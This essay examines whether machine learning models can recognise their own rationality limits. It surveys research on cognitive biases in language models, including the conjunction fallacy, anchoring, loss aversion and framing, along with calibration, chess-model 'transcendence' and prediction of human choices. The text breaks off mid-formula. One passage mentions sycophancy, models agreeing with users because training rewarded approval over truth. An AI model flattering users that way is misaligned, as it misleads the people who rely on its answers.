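# Can machine learning recognise the limits of its own rationality, and what would that require?

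## What would it mean for a machine to recognise the limits of its rationality?

Machine learning systems find patterns in examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Many of the examples come from people, such as text they wrote, photographs they labelled, loans they approved and answers they preferred. People make errors in reasoning, many of which psychologists have catalogued, so a system that learns from human records can pick up human mistakes along with human knowledge. It is much less clear whether the system can tell that this has happened or do anything about it.

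To recognise a limit, a system needs to hold information about the limit and behave differently because of it, but it does not need to be conscious. For instance, it might lower its confidence, check its work, ask for help or decline to answer (abstention).

The question comes partly from critics such as the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli, whose 2019 essay *How a Machine Learns and Fails* charged that artificial intelligence lacks a "methodology of error". He borrowed the idea from David Bates, a scholar of the Enlightenment, who argued that thinkers of that period gave error a central role in the search for knowledge. Pasquinelli granted that machine learning runs on formulas for error correction, but complained that developers use them to reduce a number and seldom discuss what kinds of error their methods produce or how those errors affect people. The essay predates today's language models,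 and researchers have since measured many of the faults it lists. But a problem behind the charge remains. When a system learns by reducing the difference between its outputs and human labels, that difference doesn't show whether the labels themselves are wrong.

### The standard, and how people depart from it

Calling a judgement mistaken requires a standard. The usual one, as Doyle (1997), in *Bounded Rationality*, summarises it, requires a decision-maker to maximise expected utility, with a complete and consistent order of preferences and a consistent set of probabilities. Utility is a number for how much the decision-maker values an outcome. The expected utility of an action *a* is the value of each possible outcome *o*, weighted by its probability and added up:

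EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

A coin toss that wins $6 on tails and loses $5 on heads has an expected value of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5, or 50 cents. Someone who values each dollar equally should accept the bet.

Beliefs have their own rule. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a test flags 9 of them but also 99 of the 990 healthy people. Someone who tests positive then has a 9 in 108 chance of having the disease, or about 8%. Many people guess far higher because they focus on the test's accuracy and forget that the disease is rare.

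This standard requires consistency but does not specify what anyone ought to want. It is also not the only standard of rationality. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, found no single definition of a rational agent in the field. Some researchers mean correct reasoning, while others mean behaviour that gets the best expected result. They also point out that behaviour that looks irrational can be useful, as when a learning system takes random actions to explore.

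No real reasoner fully meets the standard. Neither a person nor a computer can examine every line of play in chess. In 1955 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, asked for an account of choice that fits "the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). Rationality within such limits is called bounded rationality. On Simon's account people "satisfice", meaning they set a level that would be good enough and take the first option that reaches it. A house-hunter who does this may miss the best house without making a mistake, because finding it would have taken more time and effort than it was worth.

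Other departures are harder to excuse. A bathroom scale that reads a little high one day and a little low the next makes random errors, and averaging many readings removes most of them. If the scale always reads two kilos heavy, averaging doesn't help. A cognitive bias is this second kind of error, a departure from the standard in the same direction each time. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, cite an experiment on criminal sentencing in which the participants first threw two dice. Those who threw a 3 proposed sentences of 5.28 months on average, and those who threw a 9 proposed 7.81. The distinction matters for machine learning because a model that learns from thousands of judges will tend to average out their random errors but keep any bias they share.

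Calling a machine biased does not require assuming that it thinks. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on whether language models have minds, says that "bias" can simply mean "unexpected but systematic deviations from optimal task-performance".

The best-known example comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who published it in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Which is more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement? People frequently choose the second. Yet every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can never be more probable than the first:

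P(teller and feminist) ≤ P(teller)

Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The usual explanation, set out in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), is the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge probability by how well Linda matches a stereotype. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) states that no Bayesian model can satisfy the conjunction fallacy, so even unusual beliefs about bank tellers cannot justify the answer. Some psychologists object that readers take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, in which case they gave a sensible answer to a different question.

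### How a model learns from people

The oldest approach uses records of past decisions. A developer collects cases with known inputs and outcomes, such as loan applications and the loan officers' decisions. A learning algorithm then adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs are close to the recorded outcomes, and the developer applies the function to new applications. If the officers were too harsh on some group of applicants, a function that closely copies their decisions will also be too harsh on that group.

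Language models begin differently, with pretraining. The developer feeds a neural network an enormous amount of text, one fragment at a time, and the network assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the continuation the human author actually wrote slightly more probable. After very many of these steps, the network has learned grammar, facts, arguments and styles of argument. It also learns common errors, because the procedure rewards matching the text whether or not the text is true.

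Developers then fine-tune the model on much smaller sets of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions paired with good answers. Many then add learning from human feedback. Raters pick the better of two answers to the same question, a second model learns to score answers by predicting the raters' picks, and further training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. This teaches the model what raters approve of, which is close to what is correct only as far as raters can judge correctness. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, note that early discussions of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, attributed it to training for approval at the expense of truth.

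Developers train recent models on human opinion and also on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. On those problems, training can make a model better than the people it first imitated.

Whichever route a developer takes, the result is a very long list of weights. Lee (2022) argued in *Limits of Machines, Limits of Humans* that people would not accept a description of the billions of arithmetical operations behind a decision as an explanation. Some researchers study the internals of models, but most of the evidence on bias comes from asking a model questions and looking at its answers, which are easy to over-interpret.

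### Reproducing, representing and correcting an error

When someone says that a model "knows about" a human error, they may mean that it reproduces the error, represents it as an error, or corrects for it in its own decisions. The Linda problem shows how much these differ.

A model that picks the feminist bank teller reproduces the error, but imitation is enough to explain that. A correct answer is harder to interpret, because the Linda problem is so famous that its solution may have appeared many times in a model's training data. Researchers therefore alter the problem. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) replaces Linda with Bob, a keen environmentalist, and the options are that he works for a renewable energy company, or that he works for one and also belongs to an environmental advocacy group. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) keeps Linda's story but adds that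 she is active in the feminist movement, then offers the choice between "bank teller" and "active in the feminist movement". The second option is now correct, so a model that has merely learned to answer "bank teller" whenever Linda appears will get it wrong.

Imperatrice and colleagues showed how much a disguise can matter by testing Jev, a commercial model that returns choices and probabilities instead of written text. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original Linda type of problem, but wrongly in all 500 responses to an adapted version with the same logic. The team then wrote 30 further scenarios and collected 15,000 responses, of which 54% were wrong. Nine scenarios produced only wrong answers and eleven produced only right ones. These results show that a correct answer to the famous problem is little evidence that the error is gone. They concern one model built for fast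 judgements, and they do not prove that Jev had memorised the original.

To represent the error, the model must also be able to explain the conjunction fallacy, pick out cases of it, or predict that people will fall for it. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could define and use 32 concepts, 11 of them psychological biases. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. In one test of use, the models judged whether the writer of an internet forum post displayed a given bias. When a model had defined the bias correctly, it agreed with a panel of psychologists only about 59% to 69% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would score 50%. The same models did much better when asked to write examples of a bias. Whether a stranger's post shows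 a particular bias is a matter of judgement, and there were only 40 posts, so some of the shortfall may be due to the labels. The models also date from early 2025 or before. Still, a model's ability to define a bias was clearly a poor guide to how well it did the other tasks.

Correcting for the conjunction fallacy means that the model, while making its own choice, recognises that one option includes the other and ranks the broader option as at least as probable. It does this even when the story makes the narrower option seem more likely and nobody has mentioned fallacies. If a user has to add "beware of the conjunction fallacy", the user has done part of the correcting.

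Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, best illustrates the gap between labelling a bias and correcting it. Researchers express it as a ratio, where 1 means equal weight. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) offered coin-toss bets like the one above to GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, two models from 2024. GPT-4o's ratio was 1.09 when it was given nothing to read, 1.79 after it received the abstract of a review that reported strong loss aversion in people, and 1.04 after an abstract that reported almost none. Qwen's ratio moved in the same direction, though much less. According to Yechiam and Tarabeih, the models copied loss aversion even though the papers describe it as a bias.

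The models were instructed to answer using only the information provided, which could reasonably be read as a request to answer as the people in the paper would. So although the experiment shows that text describing a bias as a bias can make a model more biased, it does not show that the models were unable to correct themselves.

Good decisions do not prove self-knowledge either. A pocket calculator that multiplies probabilities will never commit the conjunction fallacy, but it contains no representation of the fallacy. The method in *Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) separates detecting a bias from correcting it. Following the steps people use to correct their own biases, the model first determines whether a bias is present, then analyses it, and only then tries to remove it.

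### Confidence, and what it leaves out

A system that cannot find its own errors might still be able to estimate how often it makes them. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%. It is well calibrated at that level if 90 are right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 70 are.

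Calibration describes groups of answers, as Imperatrice and colleagues point out, and guarantees nothing about any single answer. Jev's developer trained its probabilities to be calibrated against outcomes, yet on the adapted Linda problem it put about 97% on the wrong option. An average over thousands of easier questions can hide such a failure. Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

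A single confidence figure also doesn't show why the model is uncertain. Sometimes the model lacks a fact, such as the share of bank tellers who are active feminists. Looking it up or admitting ignorance would then help.

Sometimes a model has every fact it needs but reasons badly. Avena and colleagues rewrote the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show with a prize behind one of three doors. In their version, two doors hide sheep and the third a car, and the contestant secretly wants one particular sheep, for which a billionaire would pay a fortune. The contestant picks a door. The host, who cannot tell the sheep apart, opens one of the other doors at random among those that hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary sheep. If the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the chance was only one half. By Bayes' rule,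 the contestant's door now has a two-thirds chance of hiding the valuable sheep, so the contestant should stay put. Several models recommended switching, which is the correct answer to the original puzzle, and more facts would not have helped them. Mancoridis and colleagues similarly observe that fact-checking exposes an invented fact, while a faulty grasp of a concept shows up only through inconsistencies in how a model uses it.

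Sometimes the method cannot settle the question at all. The classic case in computing is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Many individual programs are still easy to judge, but no amount of extra data or computing power will produce the general procedure. Learning from people has a similar, more modest limit. If a model's only data is that people chose the feminist bank teller, those choices, however many there are, cannot show whether people misjudged the probabilities or took the question to mean something else.

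## Which human errors do models learn, and which do they outgrow?

A model trained on human text could in principle copy every error in it, but in experiments some human errors fade as models improve, while others become more common. Models also make errors that people rarely make.

Errors of that last sort were common in early chatbots. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2023 or earlier on twelve versions of classic puzzles, including the Linda problem, giving each model every version ten times. GPT-4 did best, with correct answers and sound reasoning 69% of the time. GPT-3.5 gave the typical human wrong answer more often than any other model, in 22% of its responses, but another 44% were wrong in some other way. On the Monty Hall problem, the smallest Llama 2 model produced the argument that switching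 doors makes no difference because the contestant will either win or lose.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also describe earlier work by Hagendorff and colleagues, who gave OpenAI's models questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The smaller models mostly gave odd answers, larger ones mostly gave the tempting answer, and GPT-4 was overwhelmingly correct. On questions like these, models start making the human mistake only once they are fairly capable, and stop making it when they become more capable still.

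### Where the biases come from

To trace a bias to its source, researchers first need to measure it. They usually compare a model's answers to two versions of a question. One test concerns anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. The model plays a manager who must decide what share of the testing equipment to give to a new protocol. The control version simply asks for the share, while the treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The extra question contains no information about the protocol, so it should not affect the answer. If *a* is the answer to the control version and *b* the answer to the treatment version, the bias score is:

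score = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A model that answers 50% and then 60% scores 10/60, or about 0.17. A score of zero means the anchor made no difference. A positive score means the answer moved the way people's answers tend to, and a negative score means it moved the opposite way.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used scores of this kind for 32 biases to find out which stage of training produces them. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because the developers of both models had published the training data. The developers had fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5 on Flan, a bundle of more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each model on both datasets. Models fine-tuned on the same data should show similar biases if the biases come from fine-tuning, and the two versions of OLMo should show similar biases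 if they come from pretraining. The team trained each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, to see how much the scores varied by chance.

The biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data. One example is the framing effect, a change in judgement when the same fact is worded differently, such as "90% survival" and "10% mortality". OLMo's average score was 0.52 after training on Tulu-2 and 0.47 after training on Flan, while T5 scored 0.13 and 0.11. To compare all 32 biases, the researchers measured how well the models sorted into groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretrained model, 0.028 by fine-tuning data and 0.014 at random. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

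The pretrained model was therefore the better guide, but a score of 0.104 is low and means the groups overlapped heavily. Some biases did not fit the pattern, including loss aversion, which followed the fine-tuning data. Its scores were 0.19 and 0.17 for the two models fine-tuned on Tulu-2, and −0.09 and −0.02 for the two fine-tuned on Flan. Chance also mattered a good deal. When the team fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 three times, its scores for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Someone who tested only one of those models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the training method.

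It is also unclear what in pretraining is responsible. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training text, so the experiment can't show that human errors in the text caused the biases. Some biases hardly showed before fine-tuning, such as belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. On valid arguments, T5's score went from −0.03 to 0.50 after its developers fine-tuned it, and OLMo's went from 0.04 to −0.32. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out. Alternatively, a model without fine-tuning may answer so erratically that it scores near zero whatever it has learned.

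### Mistaken beliefs and inconsistent preferences

The rational standard covers both beliefs and preferences, and models have not improved equally on the two. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put sixteen questions from psychology to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, collecting 100 responses per question from each model. Ten questions tested beliefs and had right answers determined by logic and probability. The other six tested preferences, and most of these could be used to check whether a model's choices fit any consistent set of preferences.

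One preference question uses a pair of gambles that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. In the first scenario, someone gives you $1,000 and offers you a choice:

- A: a 50% chance of winning another $1,000, and otherwise nothing
- B: another $500 for certain

In the second scenario you receive $2,000 and must choose again:

- C: a 50% chance of losing $1,000, and otherwise no loss
- D: a certain loss of $500

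Most people choose B and then C. But A and C are the same gamble once the gift is included, because both leave you either $1,000 or $2,000 richer, with equal chances. B and D both leave you exactly $1,500 richer. If *w* is what you already own and *u* is the utility you attach to a level of wealth, choosing B over A means:

u(w + 1,500) > ½ u(w + 1,000) + ½ u(w + 2,000)

Choosing C over D means the reverse, so no utility function can produce both choices. Kahneman and Tversky explain the choices with prospect theory, in which people think in gains and losses instead of total wealth. Each extra dollar gained matters a little less than the one before, so a certain $500 seems better than a gamble for $1,000. Each extra dollar lost also hurts a little less, so risking a $1,000 loss seems better than a certain loss of $500.

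GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same two choices as people in all 100 of their responses, while Llama 3 70B took the certain amount in both scenarios. Both scenarios appeared in a single prompt, so each model could have compared them. But the prompt included an instruction to treat them as completely separate, which may have made a comparison less likely.

The table shows how many questions each of the largest models answered mainly in one way, according to Bini and colleagues.

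| Model | Preference questions, mainly human-like (of 6) | Preference questions, mainly rational (of 6) | Belief questions, mainly rational (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Smaller and older models did worse on the belief questions but were often more consistent in their preferences. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, got five belief questions right, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. Claude 2 gave mainly human-like answers to one preference question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four.

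The evidence for this split is weaker than the number of responses suggests. The preference results rest on six questions, and models often gave the same answer nearly every time, so 100 responses provide little more information than one. Larger models were significantly less likely than smaller ones to answer these questions rationally, but the rise in human-like answers was not statistically significant. The belief questions are weak evidence because they are famous. All four large models solved the conjunction problem every time, but Imperatrice and colleagues' test of Jev showed that a correct answer to the well-known wording can mean little.

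A forecasting task avoids that weakness because Bini and colleagues generated the data themselves. They showed six models charts of a quantity that keeps a fixed share of its previous value at each step and adds a random shock. If the share is 0.2 and the last value was 100, the best forecast for the next one is 20. People tend to guess too high because they overestimate how long a run will last. The three smaller models made the same mistake, while the three larger ones were close to correct. But the larger models also overestimated persistence when they forecast five steps ahead or when the prompt described the process in more detail. So the improvement on beliefs seems partly real, but it was fragile in these models.

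Bini and colleagues conjecture that large models' beliefs improve because more data and computing power help the models find statistical regularities, and that their preferences become more human because developers train them towards answers that human raters like. The experiment with OLMo and T5 doesn't test the second conjecture, since both fine-tuning datasets contained example answers rather than raters' judgements. If that conjecture is right, training models to please people passes on people's inconsistencies, and fixing that would require a way to distinguish raters' mistakes from their tastes.

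### Does it help to tell a model to be rational?

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to be rational. Bini and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, telling models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. Rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, though the second result was only weakly significant. Telling the models to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors lowered rational answers on preference questions by 3.9 points. These effects are small, given that the large models often gave the human-like answer to a preference question in every response.

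More detailed help did no better. On three questions about prospect theory, the researchers spelled out the expected-utility calculation step by step, but this did not reduce the biases. In another version, they summarised Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the models to avoid the mistakes described. Rational answers then fell by about 29 percentage points, and human-like answers rose by about 20.

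This prompt was plainly a request not to imitate people, whereas Yechiam and Tarabeih's models could have taken their instructions as a request to do so. Describing an error can evidently push a model towards it, even when the description includes a warning. The authors attribute this to information overload, but a passage about people who choose B and then C may also just make those choices a more probable continuation. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

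### Tests of newer models

None of the models in these experiments is recent. Results are mixed for newer reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer.

The conjunction fallacy has become less common but has not disappeared. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites work by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgements violated the conjunction rule, compared with 58.5% of people's. Findings on anchoring are inconsistent. According to the same paper, Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, and Takenami and colleagues found less in reasoning models that negotiated prices. But Lou and Sun found that stronger GPT models still showed anchoring when asked to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

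*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models on six biases while giving them increasing room to reason. All seven showed anchoring in the human direction. On four of the other five biases, every model leaned the opposite way from people, with the strongest evidence for framing. A model with a reversed framing effect might rate a treatment lower after reading that 90% of patients survive than after reading that 10% die. That is still an error, because the two descriptions mean the same thing, but a test that checks only for the human error would count it as resistance to bias. The paper concludes that "the familiar human bias catalog is the wrong checklist" for auditing the biases that reliably reverse.

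The paper suggests that heavy training on human preferences may cause the reversal. Bini and colleagues proposed much the same cause for the opposite result, that models become *more* human-like. Both explanations are conjectures. The results may differ because developers changed how they collect and use raters' judgements between 2024 and 2026, or because the two teams' questions are too different to compare.

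Reasoning models seem to choose between gambles more systematically. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fits the formula of prospect theory to models' choices. When the prompt stated the odds, the formula matched the choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost perfectly, with correlations of 1.00 and 0.98. The correlations were 0.75 for DeepSeek-Chat and 0.53 for GPT-4.1. The formula also describes an agent who simply maximises expected value, so a close fit does not mean that a model shares human biases. The fitted values for loss aversion can't show whether it does, because they range from 0.01 for GPT-4.1 to 1,000 for GPT-5.1, and the value for the human participants is 66, whereas studies of people usually find a ratio of around 2.

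### How a learner can beat its teachers

A model trained to imitate people can make fewer errors than they do, and the Marquis de Condorcet worked out the arithmetic behind the basic explanation in 1785. Suppose 101 advisers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a shared bias makes each adviser right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

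A language model can take this kind of vote without anyone designing it to. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players find the good move and the rest divide equally among three blunders. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the good move a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. If it picks moves at random with those probabilities, it plays no better than the players did. But developers can adjust a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable option. The model raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.1, the good move's probability rises to 99.7%.

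Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this on real games. They trained small models on games from the chess website Lichess between players below a certain rating. The models received the moves as text, without the rules or a picture of the board. At a temperature close to zero, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a level of about 1,500. The improvement came mainly from a few positions. On average, the lower temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points, but in some positions it added more than five. This is what one would expect if weaker players play reasonably well until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

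Zhang and colleagues also proved that if every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, a perfect imitator that samples at the normal temperature can never do better than the best expert, because its score is the average of theirs. In practice, they found that a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players. They think this is because the players' moves were less varied, so there were fewer individual errors to cancel out. As they put it, a player rated 1,000 resembles a noisy player rated 1,500, but a player rated 1,500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2,000. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because they checked the variety of moves only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames.

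Voting cannot remove cognitive biases that people share. If 60% of the players in the example had made the same blunder, a temperature of 0.1 would have raised its probability from 60% to about 98%. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that non-experts often share misconceptions, and describe another way a learner can improve on its sources, which works if people write mostly about what they know.

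Imagine a doctor and a lawyer who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On an even mixture of questions, each scores 60%. If both write equally often about everything, a model that imitates them also scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, the model scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%, and beats them both. Abreu and colleagues show that for two experts *a* and *b*, this kind of improvement requires:

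E[(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here *r* is how well an expert does on a question, *g* is the chance that the expert wrote the text about it, and E is the average over all questions. In plain terms, the better expert on a question must also tend to be the one who wrote about it.

They tested both routes with invented facts, so that their models could not have learned the answers beforehand. When 100 simulated experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. In another experiment, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about those, and with enough experts the model's accuracy was almost perfect. The model was much worse at combining two facts when no single expert knew both, such as who founded a company and where that founder was born. It answered 34% of such questions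 correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

This could explain why models do well on textbook questions about probability. Most people get the Linda problem wrong, but the people who write about it are mainly psychologists, statisticians and their students, who give the right answer. Few experts will have written about a disguised version with a new character and setting, so the model has to generalise to solve it. This is only an inference, because these experiments used chess games and invented facts, not the text that trains commercial models.

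### What training on checkable outcomes adds

All of these routes require that somebody has written down the right answer, or at least its parts, and that the data favours it in some way. Developers can avoid this requirement when a computer can check the result. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program checks the final answer or runs the code, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. If 60% of people make the same mistake, imitation favours the mistake, but this training still rewards only answers that pass the check. Even a model that succeeds only 2% of the time will produce about 20 successes in 1,000 attempts, which is enough to learn from, though a model that never succeeds cannot learn this way.

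Zhang and colleagues' chess imitators levelled off at a rating of about 1,500, modest for a club player. DeepMind trained AlphaZero by having it play against itself, so it learned from the results of its games rather than from human moves. Zhang and colleagues note that it far surpassed Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of its time. They say that their own method only removes errors, and that it provides no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

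It is less certain whether this kind of training also improves judgement on questions where nothing checks the answers. For example, when a manager decides how much equipment to give a new protocol, there is usually no way to find out how a different share would have worked, so there is no result to train on. GPT-5 makes fewer conjunction errors than older models, which may reflect a benefit from this training, but it differs from them in many other ways. Models still show anchoring, which suggests that any benefit is uneven.

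Preferences are harder still. If someone takes the gamble on losing $1,000, the outcome doesn't show whether the choice was right. A program could check that a model treats the two versions of Kahneman and Tversky's gamble alike, and a developer could reward it for doing so. But a model would pass the check whether it took the certain amount both times or gambled both times. Bini and colleagues counted only the cautious pair as rational, which was a judgement about which attitude to risk is reasonable and can't be derived from the gambles themselves.

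## Can a model predict where people depart from rationality?

A model's ability to predict when people will make an error is one sign that it represents that error. General-purpose language models did poorly at this in one large test. A model trained on records of millions of human choices did much better, though critics dispute what it learned.

### Predicting choices between gambles

Gambles suit this kind of test because expected value provides a standard and people depart from it in a known pattern. As with Kahneman and Tversky's pair of gambles, they prefer certainty when a gain is likely and take risks to escape a likely loss. When the chances are small, they tend to do the opposite, gambling on an unlikely gain and avoiding a slight risk of a loss.

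*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models could predict people's choices between gambles. The choices came from choices13k, a dataset of about 13,000 problems, each answered online by at least 15 people. A typical problem offers $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The team kept the 9,831 problems that stated the probabilities and gave participants feedback.

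For each problem, the researchers asked the models which gamble a person would choose. The models either answered at once or reasoned step by step first. The table shows how strongly their predictions correlated with people's actual choices and with the choices given by the rule "take the gamble with the higher expected value". A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Model | People's choices, answering at once | People's choices, after reasoning | Expected value, answering at once | Expected value, after reasoning |
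|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.58 | not tested | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. After reasoning, GPT-4o predicted in about 97% of problems that the person would take the gamble with the higher expected value. The figure for people was 74%, which appears to be the share of problems in which most participants chose that gamble.

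When the models answered immediately, they made a different mistake. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 formulas for human choice to GPT-4 Turbo's quick predictions. The best fit suggested that the model usually treated people as roughly rational. In a minority of cases, though, it seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether, as if a 1% chance of $100 were as good as a 50% chance, which people don't usually do even though they distort probabilities.

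The 0.94 and the 0.61 in GPT-4o's row are not quite comparable. Each model gave one yes-or-no prediction per problem after reasoning, and the researchers compared it with the share of people who chose each gamble. A yes-or-no answer can't match a 70–30 split. If the majorities ranged evenly from 50% to 100%, a model that named the majority's choice every time would score only about 0.87. But this mismatch does not account for the result. When the researchers asked for percentages instead, GPT-4o's predictions after reasoning still correlated at 0.85 with expected value.

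One table in the paper's appendix probably contains a copying error. It puts the correlation between GPT-4o's reasoned predictions and expected value at about 0.54, which seems to contradict the main finding, but several of its entries are identical to those in a neighbouring table about people's choices. Another check in the appendix, which gave the imaginary chooser an age and gender, produced correlations of 0.96 to 0.97.

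The wording of the prompt may have contributed more. The researchers told the models that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which encourages an expected-value calculation. They also asked GPT-4o to predict a monkey's choices. Those predictions followed expected value less closely, at 0.87, but matched *people's* choices better, at 0.63 instead of roughly 0.54. Random changes to the predictions would have made the match worse, so GPT-4o seems to have had some useful information about how less rational choosers behave that it did not apply when asked about a person.

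### How much of the human departure is noise?

People may depart from expected value partly because of random error rather than bias. The choices13k participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Their choices were closer to an even split than those of students who faced similar gambles in laboratories at two Israeli universities.

The difference is clearest when one gamble is better for anyone who prefers more money to less. Suppose the options are:

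- A: $12, $14 or $96, with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%
- B: $12, $90 or $96, with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%

In some problems, gamble A is at least as likely as gamble B to pay any given amount or more. In 95% of the laboratory problems of this type, people chose A between 84% and 100% of the time. In choices13k, the range was 62% to 97%.

A simple model of noise accounts for much of this difference. It takes a neural network's predictions of the laboratory choices and adjusts them as if about 28% of the online workers guessed at random and the rest chose less decisively than the students. If the network predicts that 95% of students will choose a gamble, the adjusted prediction for online workers is about 76%. The adjustment closes more than half of the gap between this network and one trained directly on choices13k.

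Noise of this kind changes the size of a majority more than its direction. Guessing can shrink a majority from 95% to 76%, but it doesn't turn it into a minority. Chance probably reversed some narrow majorities, since some problems had as few as 15 participants, but it is unlikely to explain all the problems in which most people chose the less valuable gamble. So the noise does not fully explain the models' wrong predictions, although choices13k does exaggerate how far people in general are from rational. Laboratory data is imperfect too, because students in laboratories also often fail to follow instructions.

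### Do models learn what people expect of each other?

Liu and colleagues think the models learned how people *expect* others to act. They based this on a second experiment, adapted from work by the psychologist Alan Jern and colleagues. Jern's participants ranked 47 choices made by someone else according to how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular item. For example, someone who takes a bag with one black candy over a bag with four candies of other colours probably likes black candies a lot, but the choice reveals nothing about their preferences if only one bag was available.

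Psychologists usually model this inference by assuming that the chooser is rational, with some noise. If U_j is the total utility of the items in option *j*, the chance of choosing it is:

P(choose j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

The sum covers all the options. If one bag has a utility of 2 and another a utility of 1, the chooser takes the better bag about 73% of the time. Bayes' rule then works backwards from the choice to the utilities *u*:

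P(u | choice) ∝ P(choice | u) × P(u)

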